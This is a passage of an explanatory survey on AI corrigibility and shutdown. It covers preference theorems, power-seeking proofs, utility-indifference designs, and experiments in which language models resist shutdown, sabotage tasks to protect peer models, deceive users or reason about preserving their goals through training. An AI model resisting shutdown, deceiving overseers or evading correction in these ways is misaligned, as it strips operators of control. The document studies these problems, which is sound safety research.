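The robot would keep both biscuits if it refused all four. But it has a gap between any of these coffees and any of these teas, so it might accept the plain tea if it got that far. Refusing the tea with a biscuit therefore risks a worse drink and can't lead to one the robot prefers. Gustafsson argues that a rational agent avoids such risks, so it would accept the tea with a biscuit. By the same reasoning, refusing the coffee with one biscuit risks ending up with plain coffee, and could at best lead to tea with a biscuit, which the robot doesn't prefer to the coffee with one biscuit. So the robot accepts the coffee with one biscuit and loses the other biscuit without gaining anything in return.

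A robot that followed Thornley's policy would not have this problem. It would not accept the plain tea if it had refused the tea with a biscuit, or the plain coffee if it had refused the coffee with one biscuit. It could safely refuse all four offers.

Whether this policy is rational matters for how people ought to choose, but an engineer only needs to know whether a machine could follow it. Gustafsson notes that his argument against circular preferences is meant to show only that they are irrational, not that they have bad effects. Coherence arguments about AI are used to predict that pressure to perform well will remove violations of the axioms, so they require that violations have bad effects. If an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid every sure loss by remembering what it has turned down, the gaps do not cause the losses that were supposed to lead to their removal.

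The failure of the argument for completeness also weakens the arguments for the other axioms. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity and for the usual form of independence assume completeness. For continuity, he offers only something close to a money pump, in which an agent pays a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of a benefit.

### How much pressure is there?

An agent that is vulnerable to money pumps might still lose little in practice. To exploit it, somebody would have to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to trade. Most real exploitation works through fraud, threats or better information, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect an agent from those. Many companies survive in competitive markets with boards that decide by majority vote, even though such votes can produce circular preferences when no member's own preferences are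 circular.

Obeying the axioms also has disadvantages. An agent with a detailed picture of the world can't feasibly calculate expected utilities exactly, and any effort it spends on making its preferences consistent can't go towards improving its knowledge or skills. So a highly capable agent won't necessarily be immune to every possible money pump.

A weaker version of the argument survives these points. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence pushes advanced AI towards consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. This push might be strong against circular preferences, which waste resources whenever the agent acts on them, and weak against preferential gaps. Shah argues that coherence theorems can't show by themselves that AI is dangerous, because the case also requires an explanation of why an AI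 system would have goals. He thinks there are plausible arguments that it would.

### Do incomplete preferences complete themselves?

John Wentworth and David Lorell give a different reason to expect gaps to disappear. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), they argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences misses gains that it could obtain by completing them. Wentworth had argued four years earlier that nothing was wrong with incomplete preferences, but Nate Soares, the lead author of *Corrigibility*, persuaded him otherwise.

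Their example is a pair of friends who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both of them prefer the new one. The pair behaves like a single agent with gaps. These are their utilities for three of the toppings:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy. They could sign a contract to give up their vetoes. The pair would then rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, leaving no two toppings unranked.

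This contract could leave one of them worse off. Suppose they expect 10 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 30 chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni. David would gain 2 units of utility on each of the 10 swaps and lose 1 unit on each of the 30, leaving him 10 units worse off. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. If John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 1/3, they can expect 10 swaps of each type. Leaving aside any effects on later trades, the expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, 10 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, and each friend expects to gain 10 units.

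Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps of this type has an incentive to commit to more complete preferences or modify itself to have them. They see this as a serious obstacle to using gaps to make agents shutdownable. They also list weak points in their argument. It assumes that the friends look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and that they agree on which offers are likely.

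Sami Petersen challenges the assumption that the pair of friends considers only the next swap and keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proposes a rule for agents that plan further ahead. The agent compares whole plans and may choose any plan except one that is worse than another it can follow now or could have followed earlier. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule neither accepts a sure loss nor passes up a sure gain, including in a wide range of cases where it doesn't know what will happen.

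If the friends followed this rule and knew that they could swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, they would rule out keeping the mushroom pizza, because they prefer pepperoni. They could still stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni, since they have no preference between the two. They would therefore get the benefit of the contract while keeping the gap in their preferences.

The harder question is whether repeated choices gradually remove the gaps in an agent's preferences in practice, a worry that Petersen calls trammelling. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, it will predictably end up there, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay, because it could just as well have set off towards the water.

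Petersen accepts that some trammelling occurs when the agent meets options it had never considered. Suppose the robot swaps coffee with a biscuit for tea, expecting no further offers, and the trader then offers it plain coffee. It has to refuse, so it behaves as if it preferred tea. But Petersen proves that trammelling has a limit. Suppose an agent's options fall into separate groups, such as coffees and teas, with a ranking within each group and gaps between them. In a setting without chance events, the agent always remains free to choose between at least as many options as there are groups. However many drinks people add to the menu, the robot can still choose at random between the best coffee and the best tea.

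Wentworth objected that what matters for shutdown is what the agent does after it has chosen a plan. It might choose at random between a plan in which somebody presses the shutdown button and a plan in which nobody does, and then defend that plan against its operators. In his view, the trammelling still happens, but all of it at the start.

Another commenter raised a related problem. Suppose the robot has plain coffee and knows it can swap the coffee for tea, and then the tea for coffee with a biscuit. Petersen's rule forbids keeping the plain coffee, so the robot always takes the tea, even though it has no preference between tea and plain coffee. If the tea stood for a state in which the shutdown button had been pressed, the robot would reliably cause the button to be pressed to get something better afterwards.

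Petersen answered that preferential gaps are only one part of Thornley's proposal. The gaps are meant to ensure that the agent doesn't mind shifting probability between lives of different lengths, and other conditions are meant to stop it from manipulating the shutdown button. He acknowledged that he had not yet worked out how an agent would behave if it both followed his rule and met those other conditions. His theorems refute the claim that gaps must leave an agent worse off, but they do not show that an agent with gaps will refrain from manipulating the button.

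### Redescribing behaviour

There is a much quicker argument that every agent maximises expected utility. Whatever an agent does, one can assign a utility of 1 to that exact behaviour and 0 to everything else. Even the academic who paid $60 for nothing might have placed a high value on holding each contract when they bought it.

If any difference is enough to make two outcomes distinct, no behaviour could violate the axioms, and knowing that an agent maximises expected utility would not help anyone predict what it will do. To avoid this, Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. Predictions about AI need a similar restriction on how outcomes are described, and some reason to think that real systems will care about outcomes described that way.

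Redescription also explains past choices better than it predicts new ones. An observer who sees the robot sometimes choose plain tea and sometimes coffee with a biscuit can assign the two options equal utility. But, as Petersen replied to a reader who raised this objection, that description may fail to predict what the robot does once the tea also comes with a biscuit. The standard method of inferring utilities from what people buy assumes that preferences are complete, as *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) notes, so it can't detect gaps in them.

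To predict whether an agent will give something up to prevent its own shutdown, a designer therefore needs to know how the agent chooses between short and long lives, and whether making one of them slightly better changes that choice. The designer can't learn this from the fact that some utility function fits the agent's past behaviour.

### Which designs remain possible

No theorem rules out a competent agent with incomplete preferences. Such an agent can avoid sure losses without completing its preferences, so designers can look for safe agents outside expected utility theory. However, the known ways of avoiding these losses require the agent to take its past into account. If the robot's memory were wiped between the trader's two offers, it would forget that it had turned down the biscuit and could lose the biscuit after all.

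The designer also has to give the agent gaps in its preferences, and common training methods may work against this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers collecting human preferences to train AI systems generally make people choose one of two alternatives and don't let them answer that the two can't be compared.

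## Do today's AI systems behave as the theorems predict?

Today's AI systems behave only partly as the theorems predict. Several language models have resisted shutdown in tests while they had a task to finish, but most complied once their instructions made clear that shutdown came first. The theorems discussed so far don't predict how often an agent will resist, because they take its preferences as given. Other theorems address which preferences an agent is likely to have.

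### Why most goals favour staying on

These theorems concern reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding some of its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal agent collects as much reward as possible over time. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) represents shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, and examines how many reward functions would make an optimal agent avoid shutdown.

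Suppose a robot in a corridor can enter any of three rooms and stay there, or enter the shutdown state. These four options give rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 per timestep, in some order, and the robot maximizes its long-run average reward. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible assignments, and the robot avoids it in the other 18.

Turner and colleagues prove that, in many environments, avoiding shutdown is optimal for such an agent under at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raise that share to three quarters for an environment that, like the corridor, has four places to stay. They add that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately optimal in the video game Pac-Man.

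This is because an agent has more options while it is running. Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the reward it could obtain from there, averaged over the goals it might have. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state that lets the agent choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

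The proofs cover only optimal agents in environments with finitely many states, and they give every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned behaviour is rarely optimal in complex environments and that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, but still expect their main conclusions to hold more widely.

### What a trained agent might have learned

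An agent may learn a different goal from the one its trainers intended. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level, so heading for the end worked as well as heading for the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider all the goals that fit an agent's training. They prove that most of these goals favour carrying on when the agent is in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on.

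Their proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose the agent can shut down, which earns a reward once, or go to a charging station, where it earns a reward at every timestep. It has learned a goal that gives shutdown a reward of 10 and the station a reward of 3, and it values each timestep at 60% of the one before. The station is worth

3 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …) = 3 × 2.5 = 7.5,

so the agent shuts down. Now swap the two rewards. Shutdown is worth 3 and the station is worth 10 × 2.5 = 25, so the agent carries on. Since it visited neither state during training, both goals fit its training equally well.

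If there are n states like the charging station, each goal that favours shutdown has n different counterparts that favour carrying on, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, the share is at least 90%. More states qualify as the agent becomes more patient, because a patient agent gives more weight to rewards it can collect repeatedly.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions in their proof that they would like others to relax. The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal at random from those that fit its training. It also assumes that rewards are never negative, so carrying on can't be worse than earning nothing. Finally, it assumes that the agent is patient enough and that none of the states it can now reach occurred in training. Those states include shutdown, so the proof doesn't cover an agent that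 was shut down during training.

### Do agents learn goals at random?

Thorstad rejects the assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. He imagines an agent that finds somebody's pet albino snake unattended. If no albino snake appeared in its training, the assumption implies that the agent is as likely to have learned a goal that favours stealing the snake as one that favours walking away. The agent would then have at most an even chance of walking away, and a smaller chance if it could also use the snake to scare children.

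Real models instead learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Thorstad argues that an agent could likewise learn that it should honour shutdown requests, and apply this in new situations.

Given this objection, the n/(n + 1) figure can't be used to estimate how often real agents will avoid shutdown. But the objection doesn't show that they will comply. An agent rewarded mostly for completing tasks in training could also generalise by completing them even when somebody asks it to stop. Thorstad accepts that training may include too few shutdown requests, and that adding more could improve safety.

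Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about an agent's designers. In his view, the fact that a good reward function has many bad rearrangements shows at most that designers should use some judgment. He adds that avoiding shutdown falls far short of seeking power over humanity.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow doubts that an agent with random desires would tend to protect itself. Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many things, but trying to get it would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop on the way to gather resources.

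Gallow models an agent's desires as numbers attached to complete ways the world could be, picks the numbers at random and works out which choices they favour. The agent tends to leave less to chance, to preserve its current desires and to keep more choices open for later. Gallow finds no general bias towards self-preservation, although keeping choices open will sometimes require survival.

In Turner and colleagues' model, shutdown is a single state with a single reward, but Gallow's agent can care about what happens in the world after it is shut down. A robot that wants a hospital to have clean sheets might care a lot about which machine replaces it, and some replacements would give it a reason to shut down.

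The bias towards preserving desires matters for corrigibility, since people may want to change an agent's goals as well as switch it off. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationally pursuing a goal doesn't require an agent to preserve it. Gallow thinks that understanding the dangers of AI will take less speculation and more careful empirical work.

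### Tests with an unfinished task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran the best-known experiment, in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. They gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and, partway through, told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further problems anyway.

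Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. He doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the instruction gave shutdown explicit priority over the current task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction put shutdown above everything else.

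In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated why models resist shutdown. They built a similar test, in which a model had to submit its answers at the end, so shutting down early meant failing the task. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
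| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Clear instruction that shutdown takes priority | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The low figure in the first row partly reflects a strict standard. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted it as a failure if a model did anything other than immediately take the step that led to shutdown, such as trying to save work or submit answers early. Schlatter and colleagues, by contrast, counted only successful resistance.

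The clear instruction also told the model how to comply. Gemini had sometimes produced no command, apparently because it took silence to be the way to accept shutdown. The same wording removed resistance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs. The instructions from the earlier experiment worked less well when the DeepMind team tried them in its own test, so the exact wording matters.

Gemini's written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after an instruction to allow shutdown, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or save its progress. In 89% of these cases, its reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was a trick and part of the real challenge. A model may behave differently when it treats a shutdown as real than when it treats it as part of a puzzle.

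Google DeepMind concludes that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive, but doesn't rule out a mild preference for survival. A commenter on the post objected that the models did work out that avoiding shutdown would help them finish their tasks, and that clear instructions merely outweighed that reasoning. People can't write an instruction against every harmful method that an agent might find useful.

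One of the researchers replied that this kind of reasoning, about one task in one situation, differs from a general tendency, produced by training, to keep itself running. The distinction matters for safety because a clear instruction can settle a conflict between two tasks, but an agent with a general tendency might resist shutdown even when it has no task. Thornley's theorems apply to both kinds of agent, since even a model whose only goal is to finish its maths problems prefers that nobody interrupt it.

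### Requests in the middle of ordinary work

Maths problems with a shutdown warning are unusual, so models may recognise them as a test. Biyani and colleagues built ShutdownMod to use more ordinary work. They cut off a recording of an agent partway through a task, insert a shutdown request and ask a model to continue. The requests range from a plain instruction to stop to a warning that the agent has nearly used up its budget. The model can check a digital signature to find out whether an authorised operator sent the request.

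The researchers tested seven models in October 2026, with 63,000 trials across two collections of programming tasks and one of real conversations with developers. The table gives results for Terminal-Bench 2, the collection with the highest overall rate of non-compliance. The last column shows how often a model wrongly stopped when the researchers hid an unauthorised request in a file or other data it was reading.

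| Model | Non-compliance with a signature check | Non-compliance without one | Stops on hidden requests, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 always complied when it could check the signature, but failed to comply with almost a quarter of requests when it could not. It also stopped for only one of the hidden requests. Distrust of messages of unknown origin explains this pattern better than a preference for staying on does. However, the instructions about signatures also listed stopping as one of the model's available actions, and this difference between the conditions may have made compliance more likely.

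Doubts about the sender don't explain every case. In the developer conversations, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. Kimi K3 postponed shutdown after one such request because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it.

Biyani and colleagues also sorted the reasons models gave for not complying. In 39% of non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench 2, the model called the request suspicious, and in 22% it put the task first. On SWE-bench Verified, the other collection of programming tasks, the model gave no reason and continued in about half of them. Some models misread the request. When warned that its budget was almost gone and ordered to stop, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. The reasons the models wrote may not be what caused their behaviour.

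Compliance also depends on where in a recording the request arrives. DeepSeek's non-compliance on SWE-bench Verified rose from 1.6% near the start to 6.1% near the end, where models more often wrote that they had nearly finished. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench 2 fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because it treated late requests as less suspicious. An overall preference for staying on wouldn't by itself predict opposite trends in different models and tasks.

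The low rates are encouraging, but ShutdownMod doesn't test everything the theorems cover. A model that persuaded its operator never to request a shutdown would score as fully compliant. The models also pursued goals from their instructions, whereas the theorems are most worrying for an agent that has acquired a bad goal in training. Finally, the tests are still recognisable as tests. Two other language models, acting as judges, gave an average probability of 0.79 that a developer conversation was a test, and about 0.95 or higher for the programming tasks.

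### Goals that nobody assigned

In the experiments described so far, resisting shutdown helped a model do what somebody had asked. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) looked for resistance that conflicts with the assigned task. According to Fortune (2026), they gave models a task that would lead to the shutdown of another model. All the models they tested acted to protect themselves or the other model, for example by deceiving the user or interfering with the shutdown.

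If a model sabotages its assigned task to protect another model, a wish to finish that task can't explain its behavior. But the behavior doesn't show that the model values its own operation either. The model may have learned a general reluctance to harm others from human writing, or it may be playing a role that the scenario suggests.

Press accounts in autumn 2026 described a similar study from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford. According to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), a Russian-language report relaying the German newspaper Bild, agents told to supervise another agent and shut it down if necessary tried to prevent its shutdown in 38.3% of cases. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026) attributes the study to Thilo Hagendorff and his team, but describes agents sabotaging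 their own shutdown. The 38.3% figure means little without the agents' exact instructions and a comparison with a version of the test in which shutting down the other agent was clearly the priority.

In October 2026 the safety organisation Apollo Research reported, in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without being prompted to, about how its actions in training will affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. This resembles the incentive Soares and colleagues described for an agent to keep its programmers from replacing its utility function.

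### Do language models maximise expected utility?

Several of the theorems apply only to agents with complete or transitive preferences, so it matters whether language models have such preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of hypothetical outcomes and fitted a utility function to their answers. The fit was better for larger models, which also gave fewer circular answers and chose between lotteries in ways that came closer to the predictions of expected utility theory.

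These results make it harder to dismiss a model's preferences as a figure of speech, but they depend on how the researchers asked the questions. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the preferences models express on cultural questions can change with the format of the question. If a model prefers one outcome in a multiple-choice question and another in a written answer, a utility function that fits its multiple-choice answers may not predict its written ones.

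A forced choice also can't distinguish a preferential gap from a tie. To find out which a model has, researchers would have to improve one outcome slightly and ask again. Even if a model answers consistently about hypothetical outcomes, it might not act on the same preferences when it is running commands on a computer.

### Three explanations of resistance

A model might resist shutdown because shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, because it has misread its instructions, or because it values continued operation for its own sake. These explanations can overlap, but they imply different results when researchers change one part of the test.

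| Change to the test | Wants to finish the task | Has misread its instructions | Values continued operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is already complete | Stops | Usually stops | May resist |
| The instructions clearly put shutdown first | May resist | Stops | May resist |
| Another system will finish the task just as well | Stops | May resist | May resist |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda made the first two changes, and the models complied fully each time. This is evidence against a strong preference for continued operation in the three models they tested. Misreading explains part of the resistance in the other experiments, but Grok 4's persistence after clearer instructions and Kimi K3's response to a verified request are better explained by a tendency to finish the task. Potter and colleagues' results fit neither explanation well, and their tests would be more informative with the same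 changes.

The third change would help to separate the goal of having the task done from the goal of being the one to do it. A model whose only goal is a correct set of maths answers should have no reason to carry on if another model will supply them. The researchers would have to make that promise believable, because otherwise the model would still have a reason to continue.

A model that always complies with clear instructions might still have a weak preference for staying on, outweighed by a strong preference for obedience. To detect the weaker preference, researchers could leave shutdown out of the instructions and offer two ways of completing the same task, one of which ends the run sooner. A model with no preference about shutdown would show no consistent pattern. If the model usually chose the longer run, researchers could gradually improve the shorter option, by offering more computing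 power or an easier problem with it, and see when the model switched. That would measure how much the model would give up to stay on, which is the quantity Thornley's Third Theorem concerns.

To test whether models interfere before a request, researchers would also have to give them some influence over whether the request arrives. Biyani and colleagues propose this and suggest running ShutdownMod on models deliberately trained to have bad goals.

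## Can an agent be made indifferent to being switched off?

A designer can make an agent indifferent to being switched off by giving it enough utility to make up for whatever it loses when somebody presses its shutdown button. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, described this technique, called utility indifference, in a 2010 report. The technique removes the agent's reason to stop people from pressing the button. But an agent that doesn't care whether anybody presses the button also has no reason to keep it working or to prepare for a press, and much of the later work is aimed at fixing this problem.

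### The correcting term

Soares and colleagues studied a variation on Armstrong's technique in their model of a button and three timesteps. They add a correcting term, f, to the shutdown utility, which the agent uses if somebody presses the button. For each first action a,

f(a) = E[normal utility | unpressed, a] − E[shutdown utility | pressed, a],

where E stands for the expected value, given the action and what happens to the button. Adding the expected normal utility compensates the agent for the work it will miss, so it has no reason to prevent a press. Subtracting the expected shutdown utility cancels anything it would gain from shutting down, so it has no reason to cause one. The term doesn't depend on the agent's second action, so after a press the agent still does best by shutting down.

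The agent in the earlier worked example, with utilities of 100 unpressed and 10 pressed, gave up 10 to deceive its programmers and cut the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1. Now the correcting term is 100 − 10 = 90 if it leaves the button alone and 90 − 10 = 80 if it deceives them, so the two actions are worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (10 + 90) = 100 and

0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (10 + 80) = 90.

The chance that someone presses the button no longer affects the result, leaving only what the agent loses by carrying out the deception. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent always chooses its first action as if it were certain that nobody would press the button.

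The agent can still correctly predict that the button will be pressed. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this kind of behaviour effective disbelief and compare it to betting on a coin. If an agent gets the same fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads, it will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet doesn't change its reward.

The compensation has to match what the agent would get by avoiding shutdown. Suppose a robot expects a utility of 100 if it takes the back stairs but only 80 once it reaches the reception desk, where somebody may switch it off. If the compensation is 80, the robot still prefers the back stairs. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that an agent with this naive compensation may avoid its button or turn itself into an agent without one.

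### What an indifferent agent neglects

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is starting a construction project and has to write the software for its heavy machinery. Suppose that making the machinery stop safely on command lowers the agent's utility by 1. If someone presses the shutdown button, the shutdown utility is 10 if the machinery stops and −1,000 if it keeps running.

| Software | Unpressed case | Shutdown utility | Correcting term | Pressed case, corrected |
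|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops safely | 99 | 10 | 89 | 99 |
| Ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent writes the dangerous software, because the correcting term grows to offset all the damage. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so no matter how small the saving or how great the damage. For the same reason, when the agent builds a successor or rewrites its own code, it leaves out the shutdown behaviour if doing so saves any effort. It also won't use any resources to repair a broken button.

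This fault is hard to remove because the correction is meant to make the agent behave exactly like a maximiser of its normal utility until somebody presses the button. Such an agent can't also spend resources on preparations that its normal utility function doesn't value. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version avoids this fault, but the agent still acts as if it had false beliefs and so takes bad gambles.

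The correction can also give an agent a reason to get itself shut down. Suppose the agent's normal utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when normal utility is 10. The correcting term raises the pressed case to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm because it expects 10 instead of 5.

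An agent that couldn't reach its button might instead commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it had bad luck, so that its alarmed programmers would press the button. Soares and colleagues think this problem may be fixable if the agent considers what would happen if the button stayed unpressed, rather than what it could infer about the coin from the button being unpressed.

### Keeping the balance after new information

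The formula sets the correction when the agent takes its first action, but a real agent takes many actions and keeps learning. Suppose the agent starts with a correction of 90, which makes both cases worth 100. It then gets some news, and it can still change the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1 or 0.9. Either change lowers its utility by 10 if the button stays unpressed. The table gives the expected utility of each choice.

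| News | Correction | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpressed case now worth 1,000 | Fixed at 90 | 550 | 901 | 189 |
| Unpressed case now worth 1,000 | Recalculated | 1,000 | 990 | 990 |
| Unpressed case now worth 60 | Fixed at 90 | 80 | 55 | 95 |
| Unpressed case now worth 60 | Recalculated | 60 | 50 | 50 |

If the correction is fixed, an agent that gets good news has a reason to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and one that gets bad news has a reason to cause a press. Soares and colleagues therefore note that an agent that acts over many timesteps needs a separate correction for every history of actions and observations.

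Armstrong and O'Rourke calculate the correction at the moment an agent switches from one goal to another. Their example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Humans check 1% of guests, and the robot loses 1 unit of reward for each mistake they find. It gains 1 unit for each drink it serves to a guest with a wristband. Without the correction, the robot gives wristbands to everyone, because it expects 0.99 units per guest that way and only about 0.50 if it gives them just to guests who look old enough. The correction cancels the reward that extra wristbands would bring at the bar, so the robot gives them only to guests who look old enough. It still serves anyone who has one.

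Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this arrangement isn't stable, because an agent that deleted its correction would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They suggest leaving a small fraction of the new reward uncancelled.

### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) tested a correction of this kind on a simulated agent that runs a car factory for 25 timesteps. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After the sixth timestep, the public will press a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2. The agent can give up one car in ten to lobby for an earlier or later press.

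Without a correction, the agent lobbied to delay the button press whenever it had any lobbying power, and at the highest levels of that power the button was never pressed. Raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2 stopped the lobbying. With a reward of 1.5, the agent lobbied for a later press, and with 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one. With the correction, it built petrol cars for six timesteps and electric cars afterwards, regardless of its lobbying power.

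Holtman's agent calculates the correction from the state of the world when somebody presses the button. This should also remove the incentive to build the coin-watching arm, because once the coin has landed tails, the normal goal is worth 0 whether or not the arm presses the button.

The design also gives the agent a reason to preserve its shutdown behaviour. In the model of Soares and colleagues, the utility function sits outside the world, where nothing can change it. Holtman puts it inside, so the agent has to consider that it might lose or rewrite the function. If a rewrite damaged the part that governs shutdown, the agent might get −50 from a press instead of 10. The correction would still subtract 10, because an agent with the original shutdown goal would have got 10. The agent's total after a press would then fall from 100 to 40, so it avoids the rewrite.

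The correction gives equipment no such protection. If a machine breaks down that the agent will need after the button press, even an agent with an intact shutdown goal would do badly, so the correction subtracts less and makes up the loss. In one simulation, the agent wouldn't give up even one car to prevent a fault that would stop its electric car production. Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 for any state in which an agent pursuing the after-press goal couldn't reach a minimum score. With the penalty in place, the simulated agent prevented the fault.

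The same penalty made the agent choose a controllable second assembly line for petrol cars over an equally expensive one that ignored stop signals. But it gave the agent no reason to make an engine-building line controllable, because the agent's goal after the button press counted only finished cars. Holtman expects capable agents to prefer controllable subsystems anyway, since their own plans may change. This is a reasonable guess about many agents, but the proof doesn't establish it. How to make successors safe in general remains an open problem.

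Holtman's proof of corrigibility also assumes that the agent can keep its reward function intact without losing utility. Another simulation broke this assumption by offering the agent extra petrol cars if it removed its correction. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, then began lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, it took an offer of about 5,000 cars to make the agent accept. But if the penalty is very large, the agent might devote a lot of resources to defences against meteorites, or give in to anyone who threatened to alter its reward function.

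Even when the correction works, it makes the agent a poor planner. In the timestep before the press, the simulated agent stopped production to build a faster petrol line, which it never used. This is part of the safety tax, the performance an agent loses because of a safety measure.

Indifference also leaves the button unprotected if interfering with it doesn't hinder the agent's goal. Holtman's agent left the button alone when pressing or disabling it would have lowered that timestep's production by 1%. When interference had no effect on production, the agent was indifferent to it, and when interference raised production by 1%, the agent interfered. Carey warns that designers can't assume interference will hinder an agent, because the agent might find another use for the button's parts. Holtman suggests a button that is triggered when signed messages from an operations centre stop arriving.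 The agent keeps its normal goal only while it receives them, so to disable the button it would have to forge the messages or steal the signing key.

### When an indifferent agent follows instructions

Even if an agent has no motive to influence a shutdown request, people may not make the right one. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt define a property called shutdown instructability, which requires obedience to requests, vigilance (the agent ensures that the person requests shutdown whenever shutdown is needed) and caution (shutting down does no harm, so the agent can't make itself indispensable).

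Carey and Everitt prove that an agent with all three properties gives the person an expected utility of at least zero. They then list four conditions under which utility indifference produces a slightly weaker version, in which the agent obeys every request that actually arises:

1. Any first action that is best for the normal goal, assuming no request comes, leaves the person vigilant.
2. After any such action, the agent can still obey a request.
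3. Whatever the agent does, there is some chance of a request and some chance of no request.
4. Shutting down is never harmful in expectation.

The first two conditions assume much of what a designer wants to achieve. The construction agent violates the second condition because it writes software that makes a full shutdown impossible.

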